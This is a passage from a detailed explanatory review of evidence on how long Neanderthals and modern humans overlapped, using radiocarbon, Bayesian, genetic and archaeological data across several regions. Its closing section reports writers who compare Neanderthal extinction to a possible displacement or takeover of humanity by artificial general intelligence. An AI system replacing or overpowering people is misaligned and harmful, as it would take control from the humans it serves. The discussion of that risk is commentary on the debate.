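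The lower figures are better supported because they are based on Neanderthal bones, which are direct evidence that Neanderthals were alive. The higher figures depend on Neanderthals having made the latest Châtelperronian tools, which is doubtful now that the evidence from Saint-Césaire has weakened. Both also depend on modern humans having made the earliest Protoaurignacian tools in France and Spain, but the only human remains from the industry are two teeth found in Italy. Djakovic and colleagues accept that most Protoaurignacian sites are only "well-accepted proxies" for modern humans, and say that their results cannot show who made either industry.

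If modern humans also made the Châtelperronian tools, the overlap would be longer than these figures. The same data give a Bayesian start date for the Châtelperronian of 45,343 to 44,248 years ago, more than 3,000 years before the last Neanderthals in the sample. If Neanderthals made the first Protoaurignacian tools, the two groups might not have overlapped in the region.

Measurement error is another reason for caution, because the scatter from errors of 500 years can by itself produce an apparent overlap of nearly 1,900 years. The calibrated ranges for the three latest French Neanderthals imply errors of about 200 to 560 years. OLE doesn't remove this scatter, and drawing random ages from ranges that already reflect measurement error adds more. Djakovic and colleagues consider random draws more cautious than a single average, which they rightly say represents a wide range poorly. But the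 draws generally increased the estimated duration of each industry or population, which also lengthens the estimated overlap.

Bayesian models of the same dates are better evidence of an overlap because they allow for scatter. They put the start of the Protoaurignacian at 42,873 to 41,747 years ago and the Neanderthals' end at 41,757 to 39,859. The midpoints are about 1,500 years apart, and combining the half-widths as independent errors gives an overlap of 400 to 2,600 years. Using the end of the Châtelperronian instead, at 41,081 to 40,138 years ago, gives an overlap of about 1,700 years, with a range of 1,000 to 2,400.

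Djakovic and colleagues describe OLE as independent confirmation of the Bayesian result. The calculation is independent, but it uses the same dates, so any contamination would affect both results. The youngest Neanderthals in the sample are from France, and their dates come from ultrafiltered collagen, while five of the six from Belgium have hydroxyproline dates. When Devièse and colleagues redated the Belgian bones with hydroxyproline, the new dates were thousands of years older. Djakovic and colleagues acknowledge that the same might happen in France, which would shorten the overlap.

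They also suggest that the record may have no large gaps, because the estimates go only a little beyond the known dates. They may be right, but the last few dates would also cluster closely if the measurements were too coarse to separate them.

Even if the overlap is real, Neanderthals and modern humans may have had few chances to meet. The oldest Protoaurignacian dates come from the south of the study area, on either side of the Pyrenees and in Mediterranean France. The late Châtelperronian sites are in central and northern France. At every site with both industries, the Protoaurignacian lies above the Châtelperronian. This pattern fits a modern human population that moved north over many centuries and spent little or no time in the same valley as Neanderthals.

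### A gap in Cantabria

Cantabria, on Spain's Atlantic coast, lies partly within the area that Djakovic and colleagues studied, yet the Mousterian there ended long before modern humans came. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* puts the interval between the end of the Mousterian and the start of the Aurignacian at 2,300 to 6,500 years, with a median of about 4,600. (The study counts the Protoaurignacian as part of the Aurignacian.)

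The Châtelperronian appeared briefly towards the end of this interval, after a gap of 2,700 to 5,800 years. If Neanderthals made it, they had left Cantabria and come back, probably from south-western France. The study's team suggests, only as an idea to explore, that expanding modern human populations might have pushed them into Cantabria.

The estimated interval between the end of the Châtelperronian and the start of the Aurignacian runs from a gap of 1,400 years to an overlap of 1,750, with a median overlap of 90 years. These figures are as compatible with no coexistence in the region as with the coexistence of less than 1,000 years reported in the study's summary.

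The estimated overlap depends mostly on two pieces of evidence. Only one Châtelperronian layer in the region, at Labeko Koba, has reliable dates. The early start of the Aurignacian is based on a single bone from El Castillo, with a radiocarbon age of 38,600 ± 1,000 years. Without that date, the Aurignacian begins about 1,200 years later and most of the possible overlap disappears.

The longer gap after the Mousterian is more secure, because removing the oldest and youngest dates from each phase barely changed it. The models used IntCal13, and recalibrating the dates with IntCal20 would probably shorten the gap by a thousand years or more without closing it. People may still have lived in Cantabria during those millennia, at sites nobody has found.

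A misidentified layer could also easily create or hide an overlap. Of the project's 46 new dates, 13 were younger than the industry to which archaeologists had assigned the layer. At El Otero, supposedly Aurignacian layers were roughly 20,000 years too young. At Amalda, a bone from a supposedly ice age layer was medieval. The team left such dates out of its models, but many older collections have never been checked this way.

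### Southern Italy

Southern Italy has the best evidence that Neanderthals left a region before modern humans entered it. In their 2024 study, Higham and colleagues obtained 105 new dates, 74 by radiocarbon and 31 by luminescence, from Cavallo, Castelcivita, Grotta della Cala and Riparo l'Oscurusciuto. They assumed that Neanderthals made all the Mousterian tools and modern humans made all the Uluzzian and Protoaurignacian ones.

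Only two of the sites could be used to test for an overlap, and Cala and Oscurusciuto were not among them. Bones from Cala had lost their collagen, and the model for that cave dates the start of the Uluzzian only to within nearly 5,000 years, even at 68.3 per cent probability. Oscurusciuto has no Uluzzian layers, and its last Mousterian could have ended at any time between 42,950 and 34,400 years ago.

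At Cavallo, volcanic ash from the island of Pantelleria lies between the last Mousterian and the first Uluzzian layers. The ash fell 45,500 ± 1,000 years ago, so the Neanderthals had left the cave by then. The new model dates the first Uluzzian there to 42,650 to 42,150 years ago, which would leave the cave without either population for about 3,000 years. The 2014 study used an earlier date, 45,000 to 43,000 years ago, as the start of its continental overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years.

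The gap at Cavallo may be shorter than it looks. Five of the eight dates for the earliest Uluzzian layer come from bone with little surviving collagen or carbon, and Higham and colleagues treat the result as a minimum age. Contamination would make the Uluzzian look too young and the gap too long. The deposits show a break in sedimentation between the two occupations, which is stronger evidence of a gap than the dates are.

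At Castelcivita, the Mousterian ended between 43,850 and 43,070 years ago and the Uluzzian began between 43,540 and 42,840. The midpoints of these ranges are about 270 years apart. The layer between the Mousterian and Uluzzian deposits contained just eight stone tools, which suggests that people hardly used the cave for a while. The dates make a quick takeover hard to rule out, but the deposits show no sign of one.

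The comparison is less clear across the Italian peninsula as a whole. Combining the new models with earlier ones for central and northern Italy, Higham and colleagues put the final Mousterian at 43,700 to 41,850 years ago. That range overlaps the start of the Uluzzian at Castelcivita. Its midpoint is about 400 years later than the Uluzzian start, with a combined error of about 1,000 years either way. Some Neanderthals could therefore have been living elsewhere in Italy when the first Uluzzian toolmakers arrived.

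Higham and colleagues conclude, with justified caution, that the newcomers "probably encountered few, if any, local Neanderthals". They base this on the dates, on breaks between layers at several sites, and on Uluzzian tools that do not derive from the Mousterian ones below. A layered cave could not easily show an overlap anyway, because a model that puts the Mousterian below the Uluzzian does not allow the two to overlap at that site.

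The length of the overlap in Italy depends on who made the Uluzzian. The Protoaurignacian reached Riparo Mochi, on the French border, about 42,000 years ago, while the Uluzzian continued in the south. At Castelcivita, the Protoaurignacian replaced the Uluzzian between 41,770 and 39,940 years ago. Modern humans probably made both industries, in which case two groups of them lived in Italy at once. If Neanderthals made the Uluzzian, they shared the peninsula with modern humans for perhaps a thousand years.

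In north-western Italy, the Uluzzian is almost absent, and evidence from a few sites suggests that Mousterian toolmakers survived until 41,000 or 40,000 years ago, after the Protoaurignacian had begun. Gennai, Higham and colleagues (2025) studied two Tuscan sites that might have been part of such a refuge in *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo*. They dated the occupation of Buca della Iena to between about 47,000 and 42,500 years ago, but this ends slightly too early to show a clear overlap. Hyenas brought most of the bones into that cave, although cut marks show that people were there too.

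### Belgium

In Belgium, Neanderthals and modern humans appeared to overlap until dating with better chemistry suggested a gap. In *Investigating the co-occurrence of Neanderthals and modern humans in Belgium*, Abrams, Devièse and colleagues (2024) dated bones that people had used or shaped, which directly show human presence.

Most of the Mousterian pieces are retouchers, bone fragments that toolmakers used to sharpen the edges of stone tools. The Aurignacian pieces include two split-based bone points, one from Spy and one from Goyet. An earlier version of the study, in Abrams's Leiden University doctoral thesis, *Close encounters of the third kind?* (2023), compares dates from ultrafiltered collagen with dates from hydroxyproline.

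| Estimate (calendar years ago) | Ultrafiltered collagen | Hydroxyproline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the Mousterian | 42,300 to 39,900 | 45,900 to 42,900 |
| Earliest Aurignacian | 41,650 to 39,250 | 42,100 to 40,300 |

The collagen dates would allow the two industries to have coexisted, but the hydroxyproline dates put the midpoints 3,200 years apart, with a gap of roughly 1,450 to 4,950 years when the errors are combined. The largest change was for a retoucher from Trou du Diable, whose date moved from 42,300–39,900 years ago to 48,000–43,000. A previous laboratory had dated the bone point from Spy to 38,100–36,500 years ago, and the new date is 42,100–40,300.

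The date range for the start of the Aurignacian in Belgium comes entirely from that single point. It is very unlikely to have belonged to one of the first Aurignacian hunters to arrive, so the true start was probably earlier and the gap shorter. OLE could in principle estimate how much earlier, but the region has too few old Aurignacian dates.

The attribution of the retouchers to the Mousterian is another weak point, because people made similar ones throughout the Palaeolithic. Abrams linked some of those from Trou du Diable to the Mousterian through tiny stone chips still embedded in the bone. For others, such as the retoucher from Engihoul, the attribution depends mainly on the date, so they cannot help to show when the Mousterian ended.

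The Neanderthal remains are less conclusive. Devièse and colleagues put the Neanderthals' disappearance from the region at 44,200 to 40,600 years ago, which overlaps the range for the Aurignacian point. The midpoints are 1,200 years apart, with a combined error of about 2,000 years, so the dates are compatible with anything from a 3,200-year gap to an 800-year overlap. A gap is more likely, especially as modern excavations in Belgium have found no alternating Mousterian and Aurignacian layers.

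The gap also applies only to those two industries. Belgium has two sites with LRJ tools, and at Ranis, some 500 kilometres to the east, modern humans almost certainly made such tools between about 47,500 and 43,000 years ago. If modern humans made them in Belgium too, they were in the region at about the time the Mousterian was ending. Abrams interprets the LRJ dates as consistent with a break in occupation, but this depends on who made the Belgian tools.

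### The Caucasus and the Levant

The Caucasus resembles southern Italy. *The discovery of an in situ Neanderthal remain in the Bawa Yawan* summarises evidence that Neanderthals survived there until about 40,000 years ago and that modern humans did not occupy the region before the Neanderthals disappeared. In the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, Neanderthals disappeared nearly 10,000 years earlier, but modern humans may have been their neighbours for much longer.

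Baykara, Turan and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave*, report fossils of both populations from a cave on the coast of southern Turkey. Based on luminescence dating of the sediment, Neanderthals used the cave between 77,000 and 59,000 years ago and modern humans between 59,000 and 47,000 years ago.

| Layer | Age (years ago) | Human remains |
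| --- | --- | --- |
| B1 (top) | 59,000 to 47,000 | Modern human |
| B2 | 70,000 to 59,000 | Neanderthal |
| B3 | 77,000 to 70,000 | Neanderthal |

The modern human fossils are four loose teeth and part of a jaw with two more teeth, according to Christian (2026), in *Turquie : Néandertal et Homo sapiens passent, les traditions demeurent*. The Neanderthal remains are teeth and part of a child's jaw.

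The stone tools hardly changed when the occupants did. Both populations made Mousterian tools, hunted in similar ways and collected particular seashells that they did not eat. The tools alone would look like evidence of one continuous Mousterian occupation. Researchers in Europe attribute Mousterian tools to Neanderthals, and the same rule here would date the Neanderthals' disappearance to 47,000 years ago, up to 12,000 years too late.

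Other Levantine sites show the same problem. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* describes the tools that Neanderthals and modern humans made there in the late Middle Palaeolithic as indistinguishable. The Mousterian is still a useful marker of Neanderthals in Europe, where many Neanderthal fossils come from Mousterian layers and no modern human fossil is securely linked to one. But the rule that Mousterian tools indicate Neanderthals rests on European finds and could have exceptions. A few modern humans making Mousterian tools in France or Spain would be almost impossible to detect without bones or DNA.

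Kyoto University's *A common culture of cave dwellers* (2026) suggests that the shared interest in shells came from cultural exchange between the two populations. The cave provides no direct evidence of exchange, since the fossils come from successive layers. Modern humans could have learned local habits from Neanderthals elsewhere or brought similar habits with them. The local stone and game would also have encouraged any hunters to behave in similar ways. İsmail Baykara, who led the study, said in a report carried by KEYT, an American television station, that the team "cannot yet prove direct contact".

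The length of the overlap in the Levant is very uncertain. If modern humans arrived at Üçağızlı II near the start of the range for layer B1, and Neanderthals lived elsewhere in the Levant until about 50,000 years ago, the two shared the region for about 9,000 years. If the fossils date from near the end of the range, there was no overlap. The cave's deposits cannot be divided much more finely. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, says the team dug through 30 centimetres of sediment. If this is the full sequence, each centimetre represents about a thousand years, and a small disturbance could move a tooth across the boundary.

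### Comparing the estimates

The table gives the time from the start marker to the end marker. Some of the ranges are 95 per cent ranges, others combine published ranges in the simple way used above, and the OLE figures show only the difference between two versions of a calculation.

| Region | Start marker (modern humans) | End marker (Neanderthals) | Method | Length of overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
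| Europe | Mandrin tooth | Last Neanderthals | Subtraction | Up to 14,000 years |
| Europe | Uluzzian at Cavallo | Last Mousterian or Châtelperronian | Bayesian, IntCal13 | 2,600 to 5,400 years |
| France and northern Spain | Protoaurignacian | Neanderthal bones, including Belgian ones | OLE | 1,400 to 2,200 years |
| France and northern Spain | Protoaurignacian | Neanderthal bones, including Belgian ones | Bayesian | 400 to 2,600 years |
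| France and northern Spain | Protoaurignacian | Châtelperronian | OLE | 2,400 to 2,900 years |
| Cantabria | Aurignacian | Mousterian | Bayesian, IntCal13 | None: gap of 2,300 to 6,500 years |
| Cantabria | Aurignacian | Châtelperronian | Bayesian, IntCal13 | Gap of 1,400 to overlap of 1,750 years |
| Southern Italy | Uluzzian | Mousterian | Bayesian and layers | Probably none: gap of about 300 years (Castelcivita) to 3,000 (Cavallo) |
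| Belgium | Aurignacian | Mousterian | Hydroxyproline | Probably none: gap of 1,450 to 4,950 years |
| Belgium | Aurignacian | Neanderthal bones | Hydroxyproline | Gap of 3,200 to overlap of 800 years |
| Caucasus | First modern human sites | Last Neanderthal sites | Comparison of dates | None known |
| Levant | Üçağızlı II fossils | Last Neanderthals | Luminescence and subtraction | None to about 9,000 years |

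The choice of markers affects the estimated overlap as much as the choice of statistics does. In Cantabria, using the Châtelperronian instead of the Mousterian as the marker changes the median estimate from a gap of 4,600 years to an overlap of 90 years. In France and northern Spain, optimal linear estimation (OLE) and Bayesian models of the same bones give similar overlap lengths.

Neanderthals and modern humans could have overlapped for a long time across Europe but only briefly in any one region. For example, if modern humans spread 3,000 kilometres across the continent at an average of 1 kilometre a year, and the two populations lived side by side only in a strip 100 kilometres wide along the frontier, the continental overlap would have lasted about 3,000 years, but the overlap in any one valley would have lasted only a century. If Neanderthals had already left the land ahead of the frontier,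 the two populations would never have met.

The real spread was much less regular, so the difference could be even greater. Neanderthals seem to have left Cantabria several thousand years before modern humans settled there, while others survived in France. The 14,000-year figure also starts from the possible visit to Mandrin, after which Djakovic and colleagues find no trace of modern humans in France for roughly 12,000 years. Starting from later arrivals shortens the continental overlap but leaves the same problem. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, reports a potential overlap of about 10,000 years based on Ranis, early French dates and Neanderthals around Europe, but most of those Neanderthals lived hundreds of kilometres from any known modern human.

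### How short an overlap could the dates miss?

Radiocarbon dating would not detect a local overlap that lasted only a few generations. At Castelcivita, which has some of the most precise boundaries available, the combined error on the end of the Mousterian and the start of the Uluzzian is about ±500 years, or some 20 generations. In Cantabria the corresponding figure for the Châtelperronian and the Aurignacian is about ±1,600 years, and in Belgium it is ±1,750 years or more.

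If modern humans moved into a valley and the Neanderthals there died out within 100 years, researchers would have to measure a difference of 200 years to distinguish this overlap from a century in which the valley was empty. Doing that at 95 per cent confidence would require an error of about 100 years on the interval, or 70 on each boundary. More dates per layer would help, but the calibration curve is uncertain by more than 70 years around 42,000 years ago.

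Alternating Neanderthal and modern human layers would be better evidence that the two groups shared a valley, but only if each visit left its own deposit. At Bacho Kiro, a layer less than 8 centimetres thick contains possibly separate occupations spread over more than a thousand years. If Neanderthals and modern humans had alternately occupied such a cave for a century, excavators would probably find their tools mixed together and suspect that the ground had been disturbed.

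The dates are better at ruling out long coexistence in a particular place than short coexistence. At Castelcivita in southern Italy, they make a thousand years of shared occupation very unlikely, provided that the tools have been attributed to the right makers, but the two groups could still have camped within sight of each other for a single summer.

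## Genetic dating of contact between the two populations

DNA can prove that Neanderthals and modern humans interbred and can also date when they did. People descended from both populations inherited segments of Neanderthal DNA, and the length of the segments in an ancient genome shows roughly how many generations had passed since the interbreeding. In a few early Europeans, the segments are so long that a Neanderthal ancestor must have lived only a few generations earlier, an interval far too short for radiocarbon dating to measure.

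### Counting generations from inherited segments

People inherit one copy of each chromosome from each parent, so a child with a Neanderthal parent and a modern human parent has one fully Neanderthal copy and one fully modern human copy. When that child forms eggs or sperm, the two copies exchange stretches of DNA, and the next generation inherits chromosomes that are only partly Neanderthal. If the descendants keep having children with modern humans, these exchanges shorten the Neanderthal segments in every generation.

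Geneticists measure segments in morgans. One morgan is a stretch of chromosome in which one exchange takes place per generation on average. After t generations there have been about t cuts per morgan, which gives:

mean segment length ≈ 1/t morgans, or 100/t centimorgans (cM)

Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter (2021), in *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, explain that the lengths of Neanderthal DNA segments in modern human genomes follow an exponential distribution if all the mixing happened in one generation. The chance that a segment is longer than l morgans is then e^(−tl), where t is the number of generations since the mixing.

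| Generations since mixing | Years, at 29 per generation | Mean segment length (cM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 174 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 2,320 | 1.25 |
| 1,600 | 46,400 | 0.06 |

Suppose that the Neanderthal segments in an ancient genome average 1.45 cM, counting only those longer than 0.2 cM. Geneticists ignore shorter segments because both populations may have inherited them from their common ancestor. In an exponential distribution, the lengths above any cut-off exceed it on average by the mean of the whole distribution. Subtracting 0.2 therefore gives a mean of 1.25 cM, which means the mixing took place 80 generations, or about 2,300 years, before this person lived. If radiocarbon dating shows that the person lived 45,000 years ago, the mixing took place about 47,300 years ago.

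Ancient genomes give much better dates than present-day ones. Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, used the DNA of living Europeans and could only place the last mixing between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago. Generation length is also uncertain, and *Different historical generation intervals in human populations inferred from Neanderthal fragment lengths* reports that it has differed greatly between populations for long periods. Assuming 27 years per generation instead of 29 changes a date by 3,200 years when counting back 1,600 generations from a living person, but by only 160 years when counting back 80 generations from an ancient one.

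### Two estimates from 2024

Sümer and colleagues applied the method to the early modern humans from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia, using one high-quality genome from each site. The Neanderthal segments in both genomes fitted a single episode of mixing better than two. The team's estimates of when it happened ranged from 56 to 98 generations before these people lived.

The team then used the radiocarbon age of the Ranis man with the best-preserved DNA, 46,580 to 43,400 years ago. Adding 56 generations of 29 years to the younger end and 98 to the older end gives about 45,000 to 49,400 years ago, and the published range is 45,000 to 49,000. Uncertainty in the radiocarbon date accounts for nearly three-quarters of the width of the calculated range. Any error in that date would also shift the estimate by the same amount. For example, if a trace of modern carbon made the bone look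 1,000 years too young, the mixing would look 1,000 years too recent.

The small population at Ranis and Zlatý kůň left no known descendants, so this date matters much more if it also applies to other non-Africans. To test this, Sümer and colleagues compared the edges of Neanderthal segments, where they begin and end, with those in later people. Each edge comes from one exchange in one ancestor, so people who share many edges probably inherited their segments from the same mixed population. The Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes shared more edges with ancient and living non-Africans than chance would explain.

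In *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (2024), Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues instead combined 59 ancient genomes with 275 from living people. (The University of California announcement, reprinted in Popular Archaeology as *A new timeline for Neanderthal interbreeding with modern humans*, gives the number of ancient genomes as 58.) They concluded that nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in people today came from one extended period of mixing between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, with an average date of about 47,000 years ago. According to the data files published as *Neandertal ancestry through time* (2024), they based the dating on ancient individuals more than 20,000 years old. This estimate also depends on radiocarbon dating, because it requires the dates when those individuals lived.

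The range from Sümer and colleagues is the uncertainty in the date of a single episode of mixing, modelled as lasting one generation, while the range from Iasi and colleagues is an estimate of how long the mixing lasted. Both studies centre on about 47,000 years ago. Four researchers worked on both studies, and both used the Zlatý kůň genome and similar methods, although the University of California announcement calls the studies independent. Their agreement still adds some confidence because the Ranis genomes were new.

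The average date of the mixing is better established than its duration. A long episode and a short one centred on the same time leave segments of the same average length and differ only in how much the lengths vary. Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter published a formula in 2021 by which a 7,000-year episode centred 1,500 generations ago would increase the variance in segment length in present-day genomes by only about 0.3 per cent. In their idealised simulations of 10,000 segments, they could recognise a long episode in present-day genomes only if it had lasted around 1,000 generations, but 40 to 60 generations was enough in genomes from people who lived 50 generations after the mixing ended. The ancient genomes in the 2024 study therefore help a great deal, though few come from people who lived that soon after the mixing.

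The Ranis people cannot have taken part in all 7,000 years of mixing. They were already in Germany about 45,000 years ago, some 80 generations after their ancestors mixed with Neanderthals. If mixing continued until 43,500 years ago, it was among other groups. Benjamin Peter, a senior researcher on the study by Iasi and colleagues, said in the University of California announcement that groups could have separated during the period and that some may have kept mixing for longer.

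### Where the shared mixing happened

The main clue to where the mixing happened is that people from every part of the world outside Africa inherited the same Neanderthal segments. Their ancestors must therefore have mixed with Neanderthals before or as they began to spread across Eurasia and beyond. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* suggests south-western Asia as the probable location. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old*, the first study of the Zlatý kůň genome, suggests the Middle East, although it used an older estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 years ago for the mixing.

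Comparisons with Neanderthal genomes narrow down which Neanderthals mixed with modern humans, but not where. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* matched the Neanderthal segments in 4,091 living non-Africans to different Neanderthal genomes. Most segments were closest to western Neanderthals, especially one from Vindija in Croatia, and about a quarter as many were closest to those from the Altai. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the segments resemble the Vindija Neanderthal slightly more than one from Goyet in Belgium, and concluded that most mixing took place outside north-western Europe. But the five high-quality Neanderthal genomes all come from Croatia, Belgium and the Altai, so nobody can yet test whether a Neanderthal from south-western Asia would match better.

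The period of 50,500 to 43,500 years ago dates the shared mixing, not the overlap in Europe. Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024) describes it as closely matching the archaeological evidence for that overlap, but the similar length may be a coincidence. The shared mixing probably began in Asia before modern humans had settled in Europe, and it ended about 3,500 years before the last European Neanderthals disappeared. The genetic estimate also misses meetings that produced no children and groups that died out, because it covers only mixing that left a trace in later people.

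### Neanderthal ancestors a few generations back

The early modern humans at Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria had segments of Neanderthal DNA from two periods of mixing. They had the short segments found in all non-Africans, as well as much longer ones. A later individual from the same cave had only short segments.

| Individual from Bacho Kiro | Neanderthal DNA (%) | Longest segment (cM) | Generations since last Neanderthal ancestor |
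| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F6-620 | 3.8 | 54.3 | Fewer than 6 |
| CC7-335 | 3.4 | 25.6 | About 7 (at most 10) |
| BB7-240 | 3.0 | 17.4 | About 7 (at most 17) |
| BK1653, about 35,000 years old | 1.9 | 2.5 | No sign of a recent one |

The longest Neanderthal segment in F6-620, at 54.3 cM, is very strong evidence of a Neanderthal ancestor about six generations back. The chance that a segment would be at least this long is about 1 in 26 after six generations, and a genome contains many segments. After 80 generations the chance is e^(−43), which is effectively zero. The total amount of Neanderthal DNA also fits. An ancestor six generations back contributes 1/64 of a person's DNA on average, or 1.6 per cent, and F6-620 had 1.9 percentage points more than the usual 1.9 per cent.

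At 29 years per generation, F6-620 had a Neanderthal ancestor who lived less than 175 years earlier. Sümer and colleagues give a broader estimate for the Bacho Kiro people, placing their Neanderthal ancestors within the 10 to 20 generations before they lived, or less than 600 years. This mixing was separate from the mixing shared by all non-Africans and happened much later. It may have happened outside Bulgaria, because a family could have travelled a long way in that time.

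The other clear case is Oase 1, a modern human jaw from Peştera cu Oase in Romania. It has 6.4 per cent Neanderthal DNA, the most in any modern human in the Bacho Kiro study, and *Midfacial Morphology and Neandertal–Modern Human Interbreeding* puts the Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back. Neanderthals therefore still existed less than two centuries before Oase 1 lived. The jaw's radiocarbon age is about 42,000 to 37,000 years. If the younger end were right, Neanderthals would have survived for nearly 3,000 years after the date usually given for their disappearance. However, this age may be only a minimum.

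In 2021 the Bacho Kiro team noted that all four Europeans then sequenced from the time of the last Neanderthals had close Neanderthal relatives, and suggested that such mixing was common. The Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes have since made it seem less widespread. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues now count 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia more than 40,000 years old. All have Neanderthal ancestry, but only the four noted in 2021 have a Neanderthal ancestor within about ten generations. The Ranis population may have been too small to mix again, or in Europe too briefly, or it may have met fewer Neanderthals on its way there.

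The Max Planck Society reports that early modern humans such as those from Oase and Bacho Kiro had substantial Neanderthal ancestry that people living after 40,000 years ago did not share. The DNA of living people therefore provides very little evidence of how often the two populations met in Europe.

### Late Neanderthals without recent modern human ancestors

Mixing in the other direction should have left modern human segments in Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for these in a 2026 study, which obtained genetic data from 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France. Ten of the genomes were complete enough for the test. These Neanderthals lived at most 500 generations after the two populations could first have met, so the team expected any mixing to have left several segments longer than 1 cM. Four of the ten had possible modern human segments, but the longest was 0.41 cM.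 Segments this short could come from the common ancestor of both populations, or from much earlier mixing, which *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* dates to about 200,000 years ago.

Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. This limits how common such ancestry was but does not rule it out. If one late Neanderthal in six had a detectable modern human ancestor, a random sample of 16 would still include none about 5 per cent of the time. The evidence limits the ancestry less than this calculation suggests, because some of the 16 probably lived before any modern humans had come near them.

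Modern humans were in north-western Europe from about 47,000 years ago, so the two populations overlapped in that broad area. The absence of recent modern human DNA in Belgian Neanderthals does not contradict this. The two populations may have lived in different valleys, or met without having children. Children of mixed parentage may have grown up among modern humans, so their DNA would not appear in Neanderthal bones, or may have had fewer surviving descendants. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues point out that Neanderthals were widespread, so mixing may have affected only a few local groups. Finding such DNA would have proved an overlap, but its absence is equally compatible with the gap in occupation that the dates for Belgian bone tools suggest.

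The study also looked for signs of genetic decline in the population before it disappeared. The high-quality genome, from a woman at Goyet who lived about 45,000 years ago, had no excess of the long stretches of identical DNA that result when close relatives have children together, although Neanderthals from the Altai did. This is good evidence that close inbreeding was not universal among late Neanderthals, but it comes from one person.

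Harmful mutations did not increase significantly between earlier and later Neanderthals on any of three measures. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues conclude that a growing burden of such mutations was not the main cause of the disappearance. The result makes a long genetic decline less likely, but the test used few genomes, and two of the three comparisons had p-values of about 0.1 and 0.08, not far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

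### When the Neanderthal population shrank

A population can collapse too quickly for these measures to reveal it. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) used mitochondrial DNA to estimate changes in effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals. They found that it fell rapidly from about 44,500 years ago, reaching a minimum about 42,000 years ago.

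This does not conflict with the evidence from Goyet. The woman there lived at about the time the decline began or earlier, and genetic diversity falls slowly even in a small population. A population of 1,000 breeding individuals would lose only about 4 per cent of its diversity in 2,500 years.

The decline happened while both populations lived in Europe, and it began after modern humans had reached Germany and Bulgaria. Its exact timing is less certain than the figures suggest, because mitochondrial DNA is inherited only from the mother and because Fotiadou and colleagues used radiocarbon-dated Neanderthals to set the timescale. If contamination by more recent carbon has made those dates too young, the estimated date of the decline is also too recent.

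### The disputed ages of the Mandrin and Couvin Neanderthals

Geneticists can also estimate when an individual lived without radiocarbon, by counting mutations. DNA gains mutations at a roughly steady rate, so someone who lived earlier has fewer than someone who lived later. This method is much less precise than counting generations from segments. For the Goyet woman, estimates from different chromosomes average about 46,000 years, which agrees well with radiocarbon, but the middle half of the estimates runs from 34,000 to 64,000.

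The methods give very different dates for two Neanderthals. One, nicknamed Thorin, comes from Grotte Mandrin in southern France, and the other is known from a tooth found at Couvin in Belgium. Both belong to a mitochondrial lineage that separated long ago from that of most late Neanderthals.

| Estimate (years ago) | Mandrin | Couvin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct dating, or radiocarbon on animal bones from the same layer (Couvin) | 53,000 to 48,000 | 49,660 to 44,170 |
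| Mitochondrial DNA, without radiocarbon dates for these sites | More than 100,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Mitochondrial DNA, with radiocarbon dates added to the model | 49,140 (66,430 to 30,070) | 69,050 (89,680 to 50,450) |

Both radiocarbon ages could be too young, because they are close to the limit of the method, where a trace of modern carbon can make a sample appear much younger than it is. At Couvin, the tooth could also be older than the animal bones around it, although Bossoms Mesa and colleagues think it is unlikely to have come from an earlier deposit.

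The genetic ages are also uncertain. They come from a single small DNA molecule, and changing the model's assumptions more than halves the estimate for Mandrin, so the DNA is weak evidence that Thorin lived more than 100,000 years ago. The conflict is harder to dismiss at Couvin, where even the reduced genetic estimate is about 20,000 years older than the radiocarbon estimate. However, the gap between the two ranges is less than 1,000 years.

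The Mandrin and Couvin Neanderthals do not change the estimated end date of about 40,000 years ago, since even their radiocarbon ages are more than 4,000 years older. If those radiocarbon ages are right, at least two long-separated Neanderthal maternal lineages survived in western Europe until near the time modern humans arrived. The older genetic ages would mean that both individuals died tens of thousands of years too early to have met the modern humans of Ranis or Bacho Kiro.

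## What the pace of replacement implies for gradual displacement by AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see the Neanderthals as a precedent for what might happen to people. Researchers disagree about whether AI would displace people slowly, over years or decades, or take over within a few years. The Neanderthals took thousands of years to disappear across Europe but perhaps much less in any one valley, so their disappearance can seem to support either view.

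### Neanderthals in writing about AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses the Neanderthals to argue against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that acts independently and matches or exceeds the best human ability in most kinds of thinking. People last shared the planet with comparable minds about 40,000 years ago, and Aguirre writes, "Ask the neanderthals how that goes". Aguirre expects AGI to become "a second species of intelligence on Earth alongside ours", and then to replace people. This argument does not depend on how long the Neanderthals took to disappear.

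Other writers do describe the pace. Pinheiro (2026), in *We Are the Neanderthals*, writes of a "quiet replacement" of human intelligence. The Morning Star, a British newspaper, reviewed a book by Ludovic Slimak, who led the work at Grotte Mandrin. The review opens with AI and refers to the Neanderthals' "sudden demise". glia.ca's *The Inheritors* reads William Golding's 1955 novel about the last days of a small Neanderthal group as a parable about AGI, but describes the real extinction as "a complex decline". That description fits the dates for Europe better than "sudden demise", although the end may well have been sudden for a group like Golding's.

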